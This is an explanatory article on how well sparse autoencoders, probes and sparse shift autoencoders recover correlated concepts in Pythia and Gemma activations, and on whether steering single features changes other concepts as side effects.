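A low test score can have two causes. The autoencoder may have learned separate features but the selection picked the wrong one, as in the example, or the autoencoder may have learned only a mixture. An equal mixture of two unrelated labels has a correlation of 0.71 with each. The MCC alone does not distinguish these cases.

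### How far each method held

Probes had the highest MCC up to a training correlation of 0.9, usually by a large margin. Their scores and SpaDE's held steady up to 0.5 and then fell. Among the unsupervised methods, Top-K SAEs and the autoencoders trained on differences did best, and the latter's scores held steady up to 1.0. The results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, and the probes' scores dropped sharply at 0.9.

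Publicly available SAEs, trained on large natural corpora, did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, but much better for past tense, especially in Gemma. Researchers with a large general dataset may therefore not need to build another around the concepts they want to study.

A steady MCC can mask a large fall in the correlations for science and positive sentiment, because the score averages first over the values of each concept and then over the four concepts. These two values together have a weight of only 15 percent, so if both correlations fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the MCC would drop by about 0.04. The paper also plots the two correlations separately, but it states the result for the difference-trained autoencoders in terms of the MCC.

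A true correlation of 1.0 also limits what any method could achieve. The labels for science and positive sentiment would be identical in training, so the same feature would be the best match for both. On balanced sentences, the squares of its correlations with the two concepts cannot add up to more than 1, so these correlations cannot both exceed 0.71.

Another weakness of the comparison between SAE types is that the ReLU SAEs were barely sparse, with 41 to 50 percent of their features active on a typical input, compared with less than 3 percent for Top-K. Their lower scores may come from this sparsity setting rather than from the ReLU design. The Top-K SAEs, however, reproduced only 73 to 78 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations.

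### One concept spread over about ten features

The DCI scores help explain why the MCCs were not higher. Disentanglement was high for every SAE and completeness was comparatively low, so most features corresponded to one concept but each concept was spread over many features, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

Having more dimensions than concepts can inflate disentanglement scores, as Joshi and colleagues found with artificial codes, and an SAE has far more features than there are concepts here. But the raw activations also have many more dimensions than concepts, and their disentanglement score was not high. The SAEs therefore seem to have separated the concepts to some degree.

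Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features, to count how many were needed. For most SAEs, accuracy improved little beyond about ten features, but for the ReLU SAEs it was still improving between ten and 50. With ten features, probes on the better SAEs were nearly as accurate as a probe that used the whole activation vector.

The generated sentences may contribute to this splitting. The grammar expresses each concept through a limited list of words, such as "brilliant" and "pleasant" for positive sentiment. If some features activate on single words or small groups of words, a probe would need several features to cover the concept. Checking which words activate each of the ten features would test this.

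### Training on differences

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, developed the method that trains on differences. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes two texts, subtracts one activation vector from the other, and reconstructs the difference from as few changes as possible. If activations are weighted sums of concept directions, then

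$$z = Ac, \qquad \tilde z - z = A(\tilde c - c)$$

where $c$ and $\tilde c$ hold the concept values of the two texts and the columns of $A$ are the directions. Whatever the texts share cancels out. The autoencoder has to explain only the concepts that vary within pairs, which may be few enough to recover even when the full list of concepts is longer than the activation vector.

However, subtraction does not remove the correlation. Take two concepts that each apply to half the sentences and have a correlation of 0.8. In random pairs of sentences, 41 percent differ in both concepts, 9 percent only in the first, 9 percent only in the second, and 41 percent in neither. The changes in the two concepts also have a correlation of 0.8.

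The proof that an SSAE can still separate the concepts requires that each concept change without the other in some pairs, and that the changes vary continuously in size. The table shows why the second condition matters by comparing the average number of active dimensions per pair for two codes that reconstruct every difference perfectly. One code has a dimension for each concept. The other, the mixed code, has one dimension for both concepts changing together by equal amounts and another for the second concept alone.

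| Size of the changes | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Varies from pair to pair | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Always the same | 1.00 | 0.69 |

If the sizes of the changes vary, a pair that differs in both concepts needs two active dimensions in either code, and the separate code is sparser for pairs that differ in only one concept. If every change has the same size, the mixed code represents the most common difference with a single dimension and is sparser overall.

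Voice and domain are categorical, so it is not clear that the proof covers the sentences Mueller and colleagues used, although a model may encode some of these concepts more strongly in one sentence than in another. At a true correlation of 1.0, no pair would change science without also changing positive sentiment, and the first condition would fail as well. The theory does not predict the steady score at 1.0, although Mueller and colleagues attribute the score to it. Some of the SSAEs' advantage could come from the difference in layers, since Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the last layer and the other SAEs on a middle one. In pilot tests, the other SAEs tended to do worse on the last layer.

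The results of Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues show how much the choice of pairs can matter. The table gives MCCs for Gemma-2-2B, with the best of four ordinary SAEs in the third column.

| Text pairs | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| two concepts, either or both change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| two correlated concepts, at most one changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
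| biographies with gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| sycophancy examples | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The large advantage appears only in the third row, where the pairs break the correlation. Mueller and colleagues drew their pairs at random, which does not break the correlation. On the biographies, the SSAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.21 across runs, so its lead over ordinary SAEs there could easily be due to chance.

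### Steering the best feature

High disentanglement suggests that changing a concept's best feature should leave the other concepts alone. Mueller and colleagues set the feature to five times its highest training activation and let the model continue its computation. Probes on the last layer, trained on uncorrelated sentences, measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. With $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in concept $j$ after steering the feature for concept $i$, the two measures are

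$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|}$$

The sums leave out all values of the concept being steered. Selectivity is low if a feature also affects other concepts, and independence is low if the features for other concepts affect this concept.

Neither measure has a maximum of 1. For science, the sum covers seven values: two for voice, two for tense and three for sentiment. A feature that moved all seven as much as it moved science would have a selectivity of 1/7, or 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.29, they move about half as much as science on average, and at 0.84 about a sixth as much. The table shows the averages over concepts.

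| SAE and training correlation | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SSAE, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| SSAE, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Steering usually raised the target concept, but it often moved several others too. Selectivity was much higher than average for some concepts, reaching 1.29. The side effects were already large at a correlation of 0.1 and were not consistently larger at 0.9, so correlation in the training sentences can't be their main cause. The SSAEs, which were the most robust to correlation by MCC, were less selective than the Top-K SAEs in all four comparisons.

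When the researchers steered two features at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. Features can therefore have nearly additive effects even when each one affects several concepts. For the SSAEs, this additivity probably follows from the setup. Their features and the probes both use the last layer, so steering adds fixed vectors to the input of a linear probe, and the effects must add up. The result is more informative for the SAEs in the middle layer, where half the network lies between the feature and the probe.

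### Why a feature for one concept changes others

A feature's correlation with a concept is measured from its activations, which the SAE's encoder computes, but steering adds the feature's decoder vector, which can also contain other concepts. Suppose feature A is active only on positive sentences, and its decoder vector adds 1 unit of positive sentiment and 0.4 units of science. If feature B is active at the same time and subtracts 0.4 units of science, the reconstruction is still correct. Training rewards only the correct total, so it doesn't force A's vector to contain sentiment alone. Raising A by five units without changing B then adds two units of science.

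Correlated data can produce such vectors. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs trained on positively correlated features mixed a positive component of one feature into the decoder vectors of the others. When the correlation was negative, so was the component, and uncorrelated features stayed separate. The generated sentences do not control for correlations that Pythia and Gemma learned from natural text, so those correlations could partly explain the side effects in the main experiment.

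Later layers can spread the effect further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same line, but few features changed the output in a consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as the country a city is in, usually had effects in several directions. Features tied to operations such as copying had even more scattered effects, since the word to copy differs between prompts.

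Such features can still be important. Removing nine Top-K features that were active during a word-labelling task cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing equally active random features left it at 93.6 percent on average.

A feature may also detect a concept without controlling it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives Gemma-2 features two scores. The input score measures how well a feature's associated words match the text that activates it, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those words in the output. Few features scored high on both. One feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

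Keeping only features with high output scores raised the score on a steering benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it against the benchmark's published SAE scores, which their unfiltered features already exceeded.

When Mueller and colleagues used gradients to find the feature with the most influence on each concept's probe, steering had larger effects but slightly lower selectivity and independence. This is unsurprising, because the method selects features for a large effect on the target, regardless of their effects on anything else.

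### Other tests and the limits of the sentences

Simple statistics can still predict whether steering will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found a strong correlation between how steerable a concept is and how well its examples separate from the others in activation space. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a measure of how well a concept aligns with the model's output correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with the steering effect across 24 groups of concepts. These results are compatible with low selectivity, because steering can reliably change the intended concept while also changing others.

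Checking only the target concept can miss this damage. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gradually increased a concept's dependence on another property that steering was supposed to preserve. A classifier recognised the new concept value in every steered example at all levels of dependence, but the error relative to the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206.

Steering one feature may also be the wrong test when a concept is spread across about ten features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering after adding features similar to the selected ones. Repeating the four-concept test with groups of similar features would show whether the side effects of the features in each group cancel, as in the example of features A and B, or add up.

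Four concepts in generated sentences are also an easy case in some respects. Every label is correct and every combination of values can occur, whereas natural concepts may overlap in meaning or include one another. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has adjustable correlations and hierarchies, such as golden retrievers within dogs, but it uses synthetic features rather than text. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of their sentences and did not test continuous concepts. Both of their models are small, and the size of the side effects and the ranking of the SAEs differed between them, so the numbers are a poor guide to larger models.

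The same design can test the removal of a concept. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark in which a classifier learns to predict profession from SAE features on data where profession and gender are correlated. Researchers then zero the features that encode gender and measure accuracy on balanced data. A new SAE training method improved the result at every sparsity level in Pythia, but in Gemma only when more than about 110 features were active at once.
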